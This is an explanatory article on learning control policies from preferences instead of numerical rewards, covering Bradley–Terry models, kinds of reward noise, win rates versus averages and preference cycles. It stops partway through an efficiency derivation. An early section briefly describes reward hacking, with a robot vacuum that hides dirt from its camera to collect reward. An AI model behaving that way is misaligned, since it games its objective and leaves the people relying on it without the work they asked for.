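# Learning control policies from preferences, and whether preferences tolerate noisy rewards

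## What does it mean to learn a policy from preferences?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns to act by trial and error. The agent usually learns from numerical rewards that grade its steps. Preference-based reinforcement learning replaces those numbers with judgements that one behaviour is better than another. The judge may be a person, another program or a formula. Researchers first tried the idea on simulated robots and other small control problems. It later became a standard part of training large language models, the systems behind chatbots, where it is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) treats this as the broader term, because it also covers ratings, corrections and advice.

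A comparison carries less information than a numerical reward, but it may still be correct when errors make the reward unusable. That depends on the kind of error and on where the comparison came from.

### Rewards and returns in a small control task

In the inverted pendulum task, a controller pushes a cart back and forth to keep a pole hinged to it from falling. Cheng, Fürnkranz and colleagues used this task in *Preference-Based Policy Iteration* (2011). Every tenth of a second, their controller receives the state, which is the pole's angle and how fast it is changing. It then takes one of three actions: push left with a force of 50 newtons, push right with the same force, or leave the cart alone.

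A policy is a rule that picks an action in each state. "Push towards the side the pole is leaning" is a policy, and so is a neural network with two inputs and three outputs. Following a policy from a starting state produces a trajectory, the sequence of states and actions.

The reward in this task is 1 for every step on which the pole is above the horizontal and 0 otherwise. Adding up the rewards along a trajectory $\tau$ gives its return:

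$$R(\tau) = \sum_t \gamma^t r_t$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$. The discount factor $\gamma$ is a number up to 1 that makes later rewards count for less. If the pole stays up for 40 steps on one attempt and 25 on another, the undiscounted returns are 40 and 25. With $\gamma = 0.99$, they are about 33.1 and 22.2. Cheng and colleagues did not use discounting and counted a policy as good enough once it kept the pole up for more than 1,000 steps, or 100 seconds.

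They also added a small random error to every push, so the same policy can produce a long trajectory on one attempt and a short one on the next. The goal is therefore to maximise the expected return, which is the average return over all the trajectories the policy might produce.

A Markov decision process consists of the states, the actions, the rewards, the discount factor, the probabilities of moving from one state to the next, and the distribution of starting states. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there.

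### Why the numbers are hard to write

The pendulum's reward takes one line, but rewards for most tasks are harder to write. Wirth, Akrour and colleagues (2017), in *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*, attribute the difficulty to four problems. The first is reward hacking, where the agent collects the reward without doing the job. For example, a robot vacuum cleaner that is rewarded when its camera shows no dirt may simply cover the dirt up. The second is reward shaping. A reward usually has to guide the agent as well as define the goal, and it can do one without the other. A pendulum reward given only after 1,000 steps would define the goal but give an untrained agent nothing to learn from. Third, some outcomes, such as the death of a patient, seem to call for an infinite penalty, which breaks the usual algorithms. The designer has to pick a finite number instead,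 which was −60 in one simulated cancer-treatment study. Fourth, a task with several objectives requires a trade-off between them, and often nobody knows what it should be.

All four problems concern how to choose the numerical reward, rather than random error in a well-chosen one. The original motive for learning from preferences was therefore mostly something other than noise, and these problems do not by themselves show that preferences tolerate noise better than rewards do.

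### A decision process without rewards

Wirth and colleagues define a Markov decision process with preferences as a tuple $(S, A, \mu, \delta, \gamma, \rho)$. The first five elements come from the ordinary definition of a Markov decision process: $S$ and $A$ are the states and actions, $\mu$ is the distribution of starting states, $\delta(s' \mid s, a)$ is the probability of reaching state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. The last element, $\rho$, replaces the reward function, and $\rho(\tau_1 \succ \tau_2)$ is the probability that the expert prefers trajectory $\tau_1$ to trajectory $\tau_2$.

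$\rho$ is a probability because the expert can err. If someone watching the pendulum picks the 40-step attempt over the 25-step one nine times in ten, then $\rho$ is 0.9 for that pair. The agent is never given $\rho$, only a finite set of recorded preferences drawn from it, some of which may favor the worse attempt. Label noise is thus part of the definition, although many methods ignore it and treat every recorded preference as correct.

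The aim is to learn a policy that makes each preferred trajectory more probable than the alternative. This condition is too weak on its own, because a tiny difference in probability satisfies it, and the recorded preferences can contradict each other if the expert makes mistakes. The algorithms therefore give each preference a loss, a number that grows as the policy or model departs from that preference, and minimise the sum. Preferences about dangerous behaviour could be given more weight, but the methods in the survey weight all preferences equally.

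An expert can compare actions, states or whole trajectories, and the hard part falls to either the expert or the algorithm depending on which is compared. Comparing two actions in one state is easy for the algorithm, which only has to take the preferred action, but the expert must foresee where each action will eventually lead. Comparing two states also requires foresight. Whole trajectories are the easiest for the expert, who just watches what happened, and they are the most widely used. But the algorithm then has to work out which of several hundred actions made the difference, which is called the temporal credit assignment problem.

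### Three routes from preferences to a policy

The most direct approach is to learn the policy itself. One method in the survey keeps a probability distribution over policies, draws two of them, runs both and has the expert choose the better result. Policies whose trajectories are close to the preferred ones then become more probable. This requires a sensible measure of distance between trajectories, which is hard to find for complicated tasks. Another method ranks policies by how often their trajectories are preferred. It needs no distance measure, but the comparisons collected for one pair of policies can't be reused for the next pair, so it needs a great many.

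Another approach is to learn the preference relation, a function that takes two options and predicts which one wins. Cheng and colleagues trained a separate classifier for every pair of actions. In a new state, each classifier casts a weighted vote, and the policy takes the action with the most votes. The pendulum's three actions need three classifiers, while a version with 17 strengths of push needs 136. More recently, *Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems* (2026) defines the whole learning problem using a preference margin $M(z, z')$, the amount of utility one would trade to observe outcome $z$ rather than $z'$. The margin only has to change sign when the outcomes are swapped, so the definition allows a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

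The third route is to fit a reward model, which Wirth and colleagues call a utility function. It assigns each behaviour a number, with higher numbers for preferred behaviours, so it cannot represent cyclic preferences. Any ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can maximise it, and it can evaluate new trajectories without going back to the expert. However, any mistake in the fitted numbers becomes a mistake in the agent's goal. According to the survey by Kaufmann and colleagues, this route became dominant after 2017, while direct policy learning went almost unused for a long time and then came back for language models.

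### The Bradley–Terry model

Fitting a reward model requires some assumption about how numbers turn into choices. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. Write $\hat R(A)$ for the total that the reward model currently gives to behaviour A. Then

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{\hat R(A)}}{e^{\hat R(A)} + e^{\hat R(B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\hat R(A) - \hat R(B))}}$$

Only the difference between the two totals matters. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) compares this to the Elo ratings of chess players, where the gap in points gives the chance that one player beats the other.

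Training then minimises the cross-entropy loss over the recorded pairs:

$$L = -\sum \big[\, y \log P(A \succ B) + (1 - y) \log P(B \succ A) \,\big]$$

with $y = 1$ if the judge chose A and $y = 0$ if the judge chose B. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) still presents this pair of formulas as the standard framework.

Suppose the reward model gives clip A of the pendulum a total reward of 2.0 and clip B a total of 1.2. The difference is 0.8, so the predicted probability that a judge prefers clip A is $1/(1 + e^{-0.8})$, or about 0.69. If the judge chooses A, the loss for this pair is $-\log 0.69$, about 0.37. If the judge chooses B, it is $-\log 0.31$, about 1.17.

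The slope of the loss matters more for noise. When the judge agrees with the model, training pushes the two totals apart with a force of 0.31. When the judge disagrees, it pushes them together with a force of 0.69, so a wrong label has more than twice the effect of a right one. The forces balance if the judge picks A 69 per cent of the time, which is how the model arrives at a gap of 0.8. The judge's inconsistency therefore serves as a measure of how close the two behaviours are.

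That reading fails for a judge who sometimes presses the wrong button. Under the plain formula, errors become vanishingly rare as the gap grows, but people make mistakes at some constant rate even on easy pairs. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed a 10 per cent chance that the human answers at random, which keeps every predicted probability at or above 0.05. A wrong label on a pair with a gap of 10 then adds about 3.0 to the loss instead of 10, so one mistake can no longer dominate the fit.

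### From 2011 to 2017

Kaufmann and colleagues trace the field to two independent papers that appeared at the same European machine learning conference in 2011. One was the pendulum paper, and the other was *Preference-Based Policy Learning*, by Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, who had swarms of small robots in mind. Nobody can write a good reward for a swarm or demonstrate the right behaviour, but an expert can often see that one attempt went better than another. Their method repeats four steps: the robot demonstrates a policy, the expert ranks it against earlier ones, the algorithm estimates the return from those rankings, and the robot uses the estimate to find a new policy to demonstrate. In a simulated maze, the method needed 39 demonstrations on average to reach the goal, compared with 140 for a search that used the expert's preferences directly, without estimating the return. The expert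 here was a rule that favoured whichever policy came closer to the goal or got there sooner.

The same authors then worked on asking the expert fewer questions. In *APRIL* (2012), the algorithm chooses queries based on what it can learn from them, and it needed only a couple of dozen rankings to learn a competent policy on two small benchmarks. *Interactive Robot Education* addresses noise in the preferences themselves, which it attributes to the expert's mistakes or loss of interest.

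Christiano and colleagues brought the approach to deep neural networks in 2017. Earlier methods had mostly relied on hand-coded features and had asked people about whole trajectories. Christiano and colleagues let a network learn the reward from raw observations and showed people clips of one or two seconds, which took three to five seconds each to judge. They trained the policy, collected comparisons and refitted the reward model in parallel. With 700 human comparisons per task, their agents nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on the true reward across eight simulated robotics tasks, although each human result comes from a single run. They also taught a one-legged simulated robot to do backflips, using 900 comparisons that they made themselves in under an hour. The method was meant for tasks like the backflip, which had no existing reward function.

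### The argument from noise

The case for using comparisons when rewards are noisy is a further step, and it has four premises:

1. Reward values contain errors.
2. A comparison depends only on the order of two values.
3. Many errors leave the order intact.
4. Order is enough to learn a good policy.

If all four hold, an agent that learns from comparisons should lose little when the reward values go bad.

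Reward values contain errors because sensors drift and human raters get tired. Pairwise preferences depend, by definition, only on the order of the returns, so errors that preserve the order don't affect them. For example, the comparisons stay the same if a faulty sensor doubles every return. But they also stay the same if the returns really have doubled, so preferences can't reveal that change. *Learning in Continuous Games from Pairwise Preference Feedback* (2026) makes this point for games with several players, where someone who observes only pairwise preferences cannot distinguish between different sets of numbers that produce the same order.

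Whether measurement errors change the order of two behaviours depends on how large the errors are relative to the gap between them. If attempts of 40 and 25 steps are measured as 37 and 29, their order stays the same. The same errors, −3 and +4, turn attempts of 40 and 38 steps into 37 and 42, so the comparison favours the worse attempt. Close pairs are easier to reverse, and an agent that is already good will tend to produce many of them. Errors that always push in the same direction are a separate problem, because repeating the comparison does not reveal them.

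The premise that order is enough looks the most doubtful. Cheng and colleagues wrote that pairwise comparisons are "in principle enough to make optimal decisions", which is right in their setting, where the comparisons concern the long-run value of each action and the agent can take the winner in every state. An order over single trajectories carries less information. Suppose one policy keeps the pole up for 30 steps every time, while another manages 40 steps on half its attempts and 10 on the rest. The steady policy has the higher expected return, 30 against 25. If the good attempts last 100 steps instead, the order of the three trajectories is unchanged, but the erratic policy averages 55 and is now better.

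A binary choice conveys the direction of a preference but not its strength, so the sizes of the gaps have to be inferred from something else. Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) start from this problem in *ResponseRank* and try to recover the strength from clues such as how long people took to answer. The Bradley–Terry model infers it from how often judges disagree, which works only if they disagree more about close pairs than about distant ones. A judge who never errs prefers 40 steps to 30 every time and 100 to 30 every time, so those choices don't show which gap was larger.

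### Derived and elicited preferences

The argument also depends on where the preference comes from. A derived preference is computed from two existing scores. *Test-driven Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Control* (2025) defines preferences this way, where one trajectory is preferred to another if its return is at least as high. An elicited preference comes from asking a judge to compare two behaviours directly. Both kinds go into the same cross-entropy loss, which does not distinguish between them.

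The four premises apply unchanged to derived preferences. A derived preference is computed from scores, so it cannot contain any information they lacked, and the scores cannot be recovered from it. Any error large enough to reverse the order of two scores also reverses the preference. If deriving preferences helps at all, it must be because the sizes of the scores were harming training. It is also easy to credit the comparison with a benefit that came from another step. For their pendulum preferences, Cheng and colleagues first averaged the returns of repeated simulated runs, which removed much of the noise before any comparison took place. They then recorded a preference only if a statistical test found a clear difference.

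When preferences are elicited from a judge, there may be no reward values to contain errors, so the relevant errors are the judge's own. The argument for preferences then depends on whether people, or the models that judge in their place, make fewer or less harmful mistakes when they compare than when they score. This can't be settled by arithmetic, and Wirth and colleagues left it open in 2017. They noted that a numerical rating contains more information than a binary preference, but that it is unclear whether an expert can convey the extra information reliably.

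Christiano and colleagues ran the same algorithm on derived and elicited preferences. The derived preferences came from a program that always favoured the clip with the higher true reward, and the elicited ones came mostly from contractors who had read a one- or two-sentence description of the task. On the robotics tasks, human comparisons ranged from half as efficient as the program's to equally efficient. On most of the Atari video games, they did about as well or slightly worse, often matching the performance of a set of derived preferences 40 per cent smaller. Christiano and colleagues suggest labelling mistakes, inconsistency between contractors and an uneven pace of work as possible reasons. On one task, a four-legged robot called Ant, the humans did clearly better than the program, apparently because their instructions to prefer a robot that was standing upright turned out to be useful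 guidance. Because the program had access to the correct reward throughout, the experiment measures how much human error hurts learning relative to perfect comparisons. It does not test how either kind of preference would fare against rewards that were themselves noisy.

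## Which reward errors does a comparison remove, and what else does it remove?

A preference derived from two scores keeps only their order. This removes any error that changes the size of the gap between the scores without changing their order, but it also removes any true information in the size of the gap.

Suppose policy A's true return is 10 in every episode (one complete attempt at the task) and policy B's is 8, so A is better. The table shows five errors applied to these returns. One learner averages each policy's recorded returns, and another compares single episodes of A with single episodes of B.

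| Error | Recorded returns of A | Recorded returns of B | Higher average | Comparisons A wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shift and scale: double every return and add 5 | 25 | 21 | A | 100% |
| Increasing distortion: square every return | 100 | 64 | A | 100% |
| Zero-mean noise: add or subtract 3 with equal chance | 13 or 7 | 11 or 5 | A | 75% |
| Rare outlier: add 500 to 2% of B's episodes | 10 | 8 or 508 | B | 98% |
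| Systematic corruption: add 5 to all of B's episodes | 10 | 13 | B | 0% |

The rare outlier is the only error for which comparing gives the right answer and averaging gives the wrong one. Both learners get the wrong answer under systematic corruption and the right answer under the other three errors. These results depend on two simplifying assumptions, that the error acts on whole returns and that each policy performs the same every time.

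### Shift and scale

Doubling every return and adding 5 doesn't change which of two returns is higher. It also doesn't change the best policy in ordinary reinforcement learning, because every expected return is doubled and increased by 5 too. In principle, then, comparing returns has no advantage over using them directly when the rewards have this kind of error.

The scale of the rewards affects how well a neural network learns. *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues, 2016) shows that doubling a network's target values quadruples the updates to its lower layers. When agents learned from the raw scores of 57 Atari games, the typical size of the updates varied by more than six orders of magnitude between games, so no single step size suited every game. Converting scores to preferences would remove this problem, but so does rescaling. The paper's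 method, Pop-Art, normalises the values using a running estimate of their mean and spread. This cut the variation to less than two orders of magnitude and kept the relative sizes of the rewards.

A shift is harmless only if it applies equally to every return. In the pendulum task, each step with the pole up earns 1. If a faulty sensor subtracts 2 from every step's reward, attempts of 40 and 25 steps get returns of −40 and −25, so the shorter attempt wins the comparison.

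Some changes to the step rewards do cancel out. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, catalogue the changes to a reward function that leave various kinds of data untouched. One of them is potential shaping, which gives the agent a bonus for entering a state and takes it back when the agent leaves. If $\Phi(s)$ is the bonus attached to state $s$, a step from $s_t$ to $s_{t+1}$ gains an extra $\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)$. Over a complete trajectory, each bonus cancels against the next step's deduction:

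$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \big[\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big] = -\Phi(s_0)$$

If all starting states have the same $\Phi$, every return shifts by the same amount and no comparison changes. Ordinary reinforcement learning also tolerates this error, because potential shaping never changes which policies are optimal.

### Increasing distortion

An increasing distortion, such as a sensor's logarithmic response, preserves the order of values but stretches or squeezes the gaps between them. If the distortion acts on the return of a whole trajectory, every comparison stays the same.

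When returns vary, distorting them can change which policy has the higher average. Suppose A still returns 10 every time, while B returns 15 in 40 per cent of episodes and 5 in the rest, for a mean of 9. Squaring the returns gives A an average of 100 and B an average of 105, so the worse policy now has the higher average. A wins 60 per cent of the comparisons with or without the squaring. A distortion must be strictly increasing to preserve the result of every comparison. A sensor that can't read above 7 would record both 10 and 8 as 7, making the comparison a tie.

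The protection also disappears when the distortion acts on each step's reward. Suppose one two-step trajectory has rewards (0.9, 0.1) and another has (0.6, 0.6). Their returns are 1.0 and 1.2, so the second is better. Squaring each reward before adding gives 0.82 and 0.72, so the first now ranks higher. Squaring preserves the order of the four rewards but reverses the order of the sums, and comparing the sums can't correct that.

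Skalse and colleagues prove that few changes to the rewards are guaranteed to preserve error-free comparisons between stretches of behaviour of any length. Multiplying all rewards by the same positive number preserves these comparisons in every environment. In some environments, the only other changes that preserve them are changes to the rewards for transitions that can never happen.

Researchers have distorted step rewards like this on purpose. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013) used reward clipping, which replaces every positive reward with 1 and every negative one with −1, so that a single learning rate would suit several games. The paper warns that such an agent cannot tell large rewards from small ones. In Ms. Pac-Man, a pellet is worth 25 points and a ghost up to 1,600, but after clipping each is worth 1. A preference derived from the clipped returns would therefore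 favour two pellets over one ghost. *On Inductive Biases in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) points out that if every non-zero reward is larger than 1, clipping makes the agent maximise how often positive rewards arrive instead of their sum. According to *Return-based Scaling* (2021), this makes some games, such as Bowling and Skiing, impossible to solve.

Clipping keeps the sign of each reward, much as a preference keeps the sign of a difference, so the Atari results give some idea of how much an agent loses when magnitudes are discarded. Van Hasselt and colleagues compared a clipped agent with one that used Pop-Art on the full rewards. In Ms. Pac-Man, the clipped agent did not favor ghosts over pellets, while the unclipped agent learned to hunt ghosts and scored higher. The unclipped agent did at least as well in 32 of the 57 games. It did worse in Time Pilot, where it went straight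 for the valuable mothership while the clipped agent shot at anything that moved and earned more in the long run. Many Atari games happen to reward an agent for collecting points often, and in those games it loses little by ignoring the size of each reward.

### Zero-mean noise

Random reward errors that average out to zero don't change the expected return, so an ordinary learner still optimizes the right objective, although it needs more episodes to find the best policy. Comparisons need an extra condition to be as safe from these errors.

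*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that a reward model fitted to enough comparisons ranks the options by their true means if the noise is independent and has the same distribution for every option. The noise can be normal or uniform, for example. The noise in the table has the same distribution for both policies, and A keeps its majority.

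If zero-mean noise differs between options, comparisons can favour the worse option while averages still rank them correctly. Suppose A's true return is 10 and B's is 8. The sensor records A's return exactly, but it adds 3 to B's in 60 per cent of episodes and subtracts 4.5 in the other 40 per cent, so the errors average zero. B's recorded return is then 11 or 3.5, and B wins 60 per cent of the comparisons although it is worse. Averaging the recorded returns correctly gives 10 and 8. If A's returns had the same noise, A would win 76 per cent of the comparisons.

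### Rare outliers and systematic corruption

The argument for comparisons is strongest with rare outliers. If a fault adds 500 to 2 per cent of B's episodes, B's mean rises from 8 to $8 + 0.02 \times 500 = 18$, and collecting more episodes doesn't correct it. But A still wins 98 per cent of the comparisons. The amount by which B's faulty return exceeds 10 doesn't affect the result, so A keeps its majority as long as the fault affects fewer than half of B's episodes.

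If the fault strikes both policies equally, the means become 20 and 18. They are in the right order, but it takes a lot of data to see it. The standard deviation of each policy's recorded returns is $500\sqrt{0.02 \times 0.98} = 70$. With $n$ episodes of each policy, the standard error of the difference between the two averages is

$$\sqrt{\frac{70^2 + 70^2}{n}}$$

Even with $n = 9{,}800$, the standard error is 1, half the true gap of 2. Yet A wins a single comparison 98 per cent of the time, because it loses only when the fault hits B and misses A. A median would also ignore the outliers, without converting the scores to preferences.

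These figures assume that few episodes contain the fault. If each episode has 100 steps, and each step has a 2 per cent chance of a spurious reward of 500, about 87 per cent of episodes contain at least one fault. The policy that happens to have more faults then wins most comparisons, and A wins only about 60 per cent of the time. Shorter clips contain fewer faults, but they also show less of what the policy achieves.

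A comparison removes a systematic error only when the error is too small to change the ranking. If the sensor adds 5 to each of B's episodes, B wins every comparison, but if it adds 1, A still wins, 10 to 9. An elicited preference avoids the larger error only if the judge doesn't share it.

### Win rate and expected return

A win rate can't distinguish a rare reward fault from a rare but real gain or loss. The 98 per cent win rate gave the right ranking only because the extra 500 was a fault. If B really does find a prize worth 500 in one episode out of fifty, its true mean is 18 and it is the better policy. The recorded returns and comparisons are unchanged, so A still wins 98 per cent of the time. Similarly, if A crashes in 2 per cent of its episodes and loses 500 each time, its true mean is 0, but it still beats B in 98 per cent of comparisons.

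van Hasselt and colleagues ran an experiment in which the rare large value was correct. A small network learned to output numbers between 0 and 1,023, but every thousandth example required it to output 65,535. Without normalisation, training worked best with a small step size, which limited the damage from the huge updates but left the network barely improving on the ordinary examples. Rare large values can therefore disrupt training even when they are real, which makes it tempting to discard them all.

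Comparisons and averages can favour different policies even when the rewards aren't extreme. Suppose one policy always earns 1, and another earns 10 with probability 0.4 and otherwise nothing. The steady policy wins 60 per cent of comparisons, but its mean is 1 and the other's is 4. In *Ordinal Monte Carlo Tree Search*, Joppen and Fürnkranz (2019) give an example in which two actions are each tried three times. The first scores 0.1, 1 and 0.1, and the second scores 0.3, 0.35 and 0.25. The first has the higher average, 0.4 against 0.3, but wins only a third of the comparisons. They conclude that the right criterion depends on the problem.

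Sometimes the win rate is arguably a better criterion than the average outcome. In a platform game, jumping over a gap usually brings the character closer to the goal but occasionally kills it, while standing still is safe and achieves nothing. An algorithm that averages outcomes may stand still because the few deaths pull down the average for jumping. In the revised version of their paper, Joppen and Fürnkranz (2021) describe a risky action that gives the better result in 70 per cent of games but that averaging would often reject. They also note that one can invert the example so that averaging makes the right choice.

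Reward numbers are also often arbitrary, which is another reason to use only their order. *Deep Ordinal Reinforcement Learning* (Zap, Joppen and Fürnkranz, 2019) uses medical treatment as an example. Any finite rewards for "cured" and "dead" imply that some number of cures makes up for a death. A designer who specifies only that a cure is better than no change, and that no change is better than death, doesn't have to choose that number.

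But a learner that maximises its win rate gives every win and every loss the same weight, however large or small. It chooses a treatment over no treatment whenever more than half the patients improve. Joppen and Fürnkranz acknowledge that this learner would accept a treatment that kills 49 per cent of patients if the others improve. Their remedy is to compare treatments first on deaths alone, and to consider other outcomes only among treatments with no significant difference in deaths. This works because it adds information that the simple ordering lacked, that death is much worse than any other outcome.

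The same problem arises when people disagree. Siththaranjan and colleagues study what happens when something that affects the judgements, such as who made them, is missing from the reward model's input. They prove that a Bradley–Terry model fitted to unlimited comparisons of randomly chosen pairs ranks the options by their Borda count, a measure from voting theory:

$$BC(a) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|} \sum_{b \in \mathcal{A}} P(a \succ b)$$

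Here $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of options, so the Borda count is an option's average win rate across that set. Their example is a chatbot that advises students on college admissions and could mention the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Suppose 80 per cent of users have high incomes and lose 1 unit of value by reading about the grant, while the other 20 per cent gain 50. Mentioning the grant is worth 9.2 per user on average, but it loses 80 per cent of the comparisons, so the chatbot learns to leave it out.

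They also tested the result on artificial data. Options ran from 0 to 1, and an option at position $a$ was worth $a$ if $a$ was below 0.8. At 0.8 or above, it was worth either $2a$ or nothing with equal chance, so its mean was still $a$. The fitted values closely followed the Borda count and differed from the means. The Borda count ranks an option at 0.9 level with one at 0.4, because each wins half its comparisons on average.

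Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that any deterministic method that uses only such comparisons will, in some cases, rank options differently from their true means, even with unlimited data. They don't think this is always bad. Comparisons give less weight to extreme values, which hurts the low-income students, but a system that catered to whoever had the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

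### Preference cycles

Win rates can also fail to produce any ranking at all. Take three policies, each with three equally likely returns:

- X returns 2, 4 or 9.
- Y returns 1, 6 or 8.
- Z returns 3, 5 or 7.

Each pair of policies has nine equally likely combinations of returns. X beats Y in five of them, since 9 beats all three of Y's returns and 2 and 4 both beat 1. Y beats Z in five, since 8 beats all three of Z's returns and 6 beats 3 and 5. Z beats X in five, since 7 and 5 both beat 2 and 4, and 3 beats 2. So X usually beats Y, Y usually beats Z, and Z usually beats X, even with no error in the returns or comparisons.

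Comparisons can form a cycle even when one policy has a much higher mean return than the others. All three policies here have a mean of 5, but raising X's best return from 9 to 90 raises its mean to 32 without changing any comparison. Z still beats X in five cases out of nine.

Mathematicians have long known about such cycles, usually in dice. *Intransitive Dice* (2013) traces them to a 1959 note by Steinhaus and Trybuła. In the best-known example, a set of four dice designed by the statistician Bradley Efron, each die beats the next with probability 2/3, the highest possible for a cycle of four. In two of the four pairings, the winning die has the lower average. *On cyclic and nontransitive probabilities* (2020) explains that a cycle can't consist entirely of certain wins, because every outcome would then have to be lower than itself. Policies with fixed returns therefore never form a cycle.

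The frequency of cycles depends on the distribution of outcomes. *Intransitive dice tournament is not quasirandom* (2020) considers random dice whose faces add up to the same total, and so have equal means. If the faces come from a uniform distribution, the chance that three such dice form a cycle approaches 1/4 as the number of faces grows. With other continuous distributions, three such dice almost always fall into a consistent order. These results don't establish how often real policies form cycles.

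A Bradley–Terry model can't represent a cycle. Since X, Y and Z each win half their comparisons on average, it gives them the same value and predicts a 50 per cent chance for every pair. A learner that switches to any policy that beats its current one could keep cycling through the three forever. One solution is to choose among them at random before each episode, since no single policy beats that mixture more than half the time. But if X's best return is 90, the mixture's mean return is 14, less than half of X's.

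### When disagreement reveals magnitudes

Comparisons can reveal how much better one behaviour is if the judge makes the right kind of mistakes. Rearranging the Bradley–Terry formula gives the difference in value from the probability $p$ that the judge prefers A to B:

$$\hat R(A) - \hat R(B) = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

A judge who follows this formula exactly, and assigns one unit of value to every ten steps that the pendulum stays up, would prefer 40 steps to 30 about 73 per cent of the time and 100 steps to 30 about 99.9 per cent of the time. The formula converts these frequencies into value gaps of 1 and 7, which are in the same ratio as the actual differences of 10 and 70 steps.

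Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this. Unlimited comparisons of whole trajectories by such a judge determine the reward function, except for potential shaping and the rewards of transitions the agent can never reach. Neither exception affects the best policy in that environment.

If the judge never errs, $p$ is 1 for both pairs and the formula gives an infinite gap for each, so only the order can be recovered. The order is enough if the agent can choose its trajectory with certainty, but not if chance affects the outcome. A judge who makes mistakes in a known pattern can therefore be more informative than a perfect one.

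A reward model trained on perfect comparisons can lead an agent to choose wrongly between a certain 1 and a 40 per cent chance of 10. The possible outcomes are 0, 1 and 10, and the judge always prefers the larger. The loss keeps falling as the gaps between fitted values widen, so the values would grow without limit unless training also penalises large ones. With a standard penalty on squared values and equal numbers of comparisons for each pair, the fitted values are evenly spaced at $-v$, 0 and $v$. This spacing comes from the penalty and does not reflect how much the judge values each outcome. The gamble is then worth $0.4v - 0.6v = -0.2v$ and the certain 1 is worth 0, so the agent takes the certain 1, although the gamble's true mean is four times as high.

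Real judges make mistakes, but large gaps are still hard to measure. Under the formula, the pendulum judge picks the worse attempt about 9 times in 10,000 when the gap is 7, and about 25 times when it is 6. If the judge also answers at random 10 per cent of the time, as Christiano and colleagues assumed, the figures become about 508 and 522. Whitfill and Slocum (2025) point out in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* that preference datasets usually contain only one comparison for each pair of responses. A reward model can partly compensate by pooling similar pairs. If the data include behaviours of intermediate quality, it can also add up small gaps, such as those from 30 steps to 40 and from 40 to 50.

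A more basic problem is that disagreement may not measure importance. Whitfill and Slocum compare two improvements to a chatbot's answer. One corrects an obvious spelling mistake, and the other replaces dangerous medical advice with accurate advice. Nearly everyone would prefer the improved answer in both cases, so the Bradley–Terry model would treat the improvements as equally large. With derived preferences, the disagreement comes from chance and errors in the scores. In the outlier example, A's win rate of 98 per cent implies a gap of 3.9. If the fault became half as common, the implied gap would rise to 4.6, although the true returns would still be 10 and 8.

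Asking a judge to compare gambles can recover reward magnitudes without relying on the judge's mistakes. Skalse and colleagues show that error-free comparisons between probability distributions over trajectories, judged by their expected returns, determine the returns up to a shift and a change of scale. If a judge is indifferent between receiving 1 for certain and a 10 per cent chance of 10 with nothing otherwise, the larger prize must be worth ten times as much as the smaller. But weighing probabilities is harder than watching two clips and choosing one.

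Another option is to ask for the size of the difference. Whitfill and Slocum asked people how much they would pay to replace one chatbot response with another, for more than 25,000 pairs of responses. The labellers reported that this took 6 to 10 per cent longer than simply choosing. A model trained on the amounts predicted new ones with 56 per cent less squared error than a model trained only on the choices. The test favours the first model because it was trained on the same kind of answer that it had to predict. The payments were also hypothetical. Still, the result suggests that the amounts contain consistent information that the choices lack. But because the amounts are numerical judgements, they bring back the kind of error that comparisons were meant to avoid.

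## How much information is lost when a score becomes a comparison?

When a learner keeps only the order of two scores, the information it loses depends on how noisy the scores are and how far apart the two behaviours are.

### The data-processing inequality

Let $\theta$ stand for the true values of two behaviours, $X$ for their noisy scores and $Y$ for the comparison computed from those scores. The data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, states that

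$$I(\theta; Y) \le I(\theta; X)$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Anyone who has the scores can compute the comparison and then run whatever method they would have run on comparisons. The best method for scores is therefore at least as good as the best method for derived preferences.

So if a learner does better with preferences derived from scores than with the scores themselves, it was using the scores badly. In the outlier example, the mistake was taking a plain average.

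The inequality does not apply to elicited preferences. Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) point out in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* that people don't compare two things by scoring each and subtracting. Comparisons and scores are separate measurements with separate errors, and the comparisons can be more accurate, as they were in the paper's experiments with crowd workers.

### Counting signs and averaging differences

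Suppose the true returns of two policies differ by a small amount $\Delta$. Each recorded difference is $\Delta$ plus noise that is symmetric around zero, with variance $s^2$ and density $g$. A learner that averages $n$ recorded differences estimates $\Delta$ with variance $s^2/n$.

Another learner sees only the signs. The chance of a positive sign is about $\tfrac12 + g(0)\Delta$, because the gap pushes a strip of probability with width $\Delta$ and height $g(0)$ across zero. This learner can estimate $\Delta$ by taking the win rate, subtracting one half and dividing by $g(0)$. A win rate near one half has variance $1/(4n)$, so the estimate has variance $1/(4n\,g(0)^2)$. The efficiency of comparing relative to averaging is the ratio of the two variances:

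$$\frac{s^2/n}{1/(4n\,g(0)^2)} = 4s^2g(0)^2$$

An efficiency of 0.5 means that comparing needs twice as many pairs of scores as averaging to reach the same precision.

If both scores have independent noise with the same density $f$, then $g(0) = \int f(x)^2\,dx$, and $s^2$ is twice the variance of one score. That gives:

- **Gaussian noise** with standard deviation $\sigma$: $g(0) = 1/(2\sigma\sqrt{\pi})$ and $s^2 = 2\sigma^2$, so the efficiency is $2/\pi$, or about 0.64.
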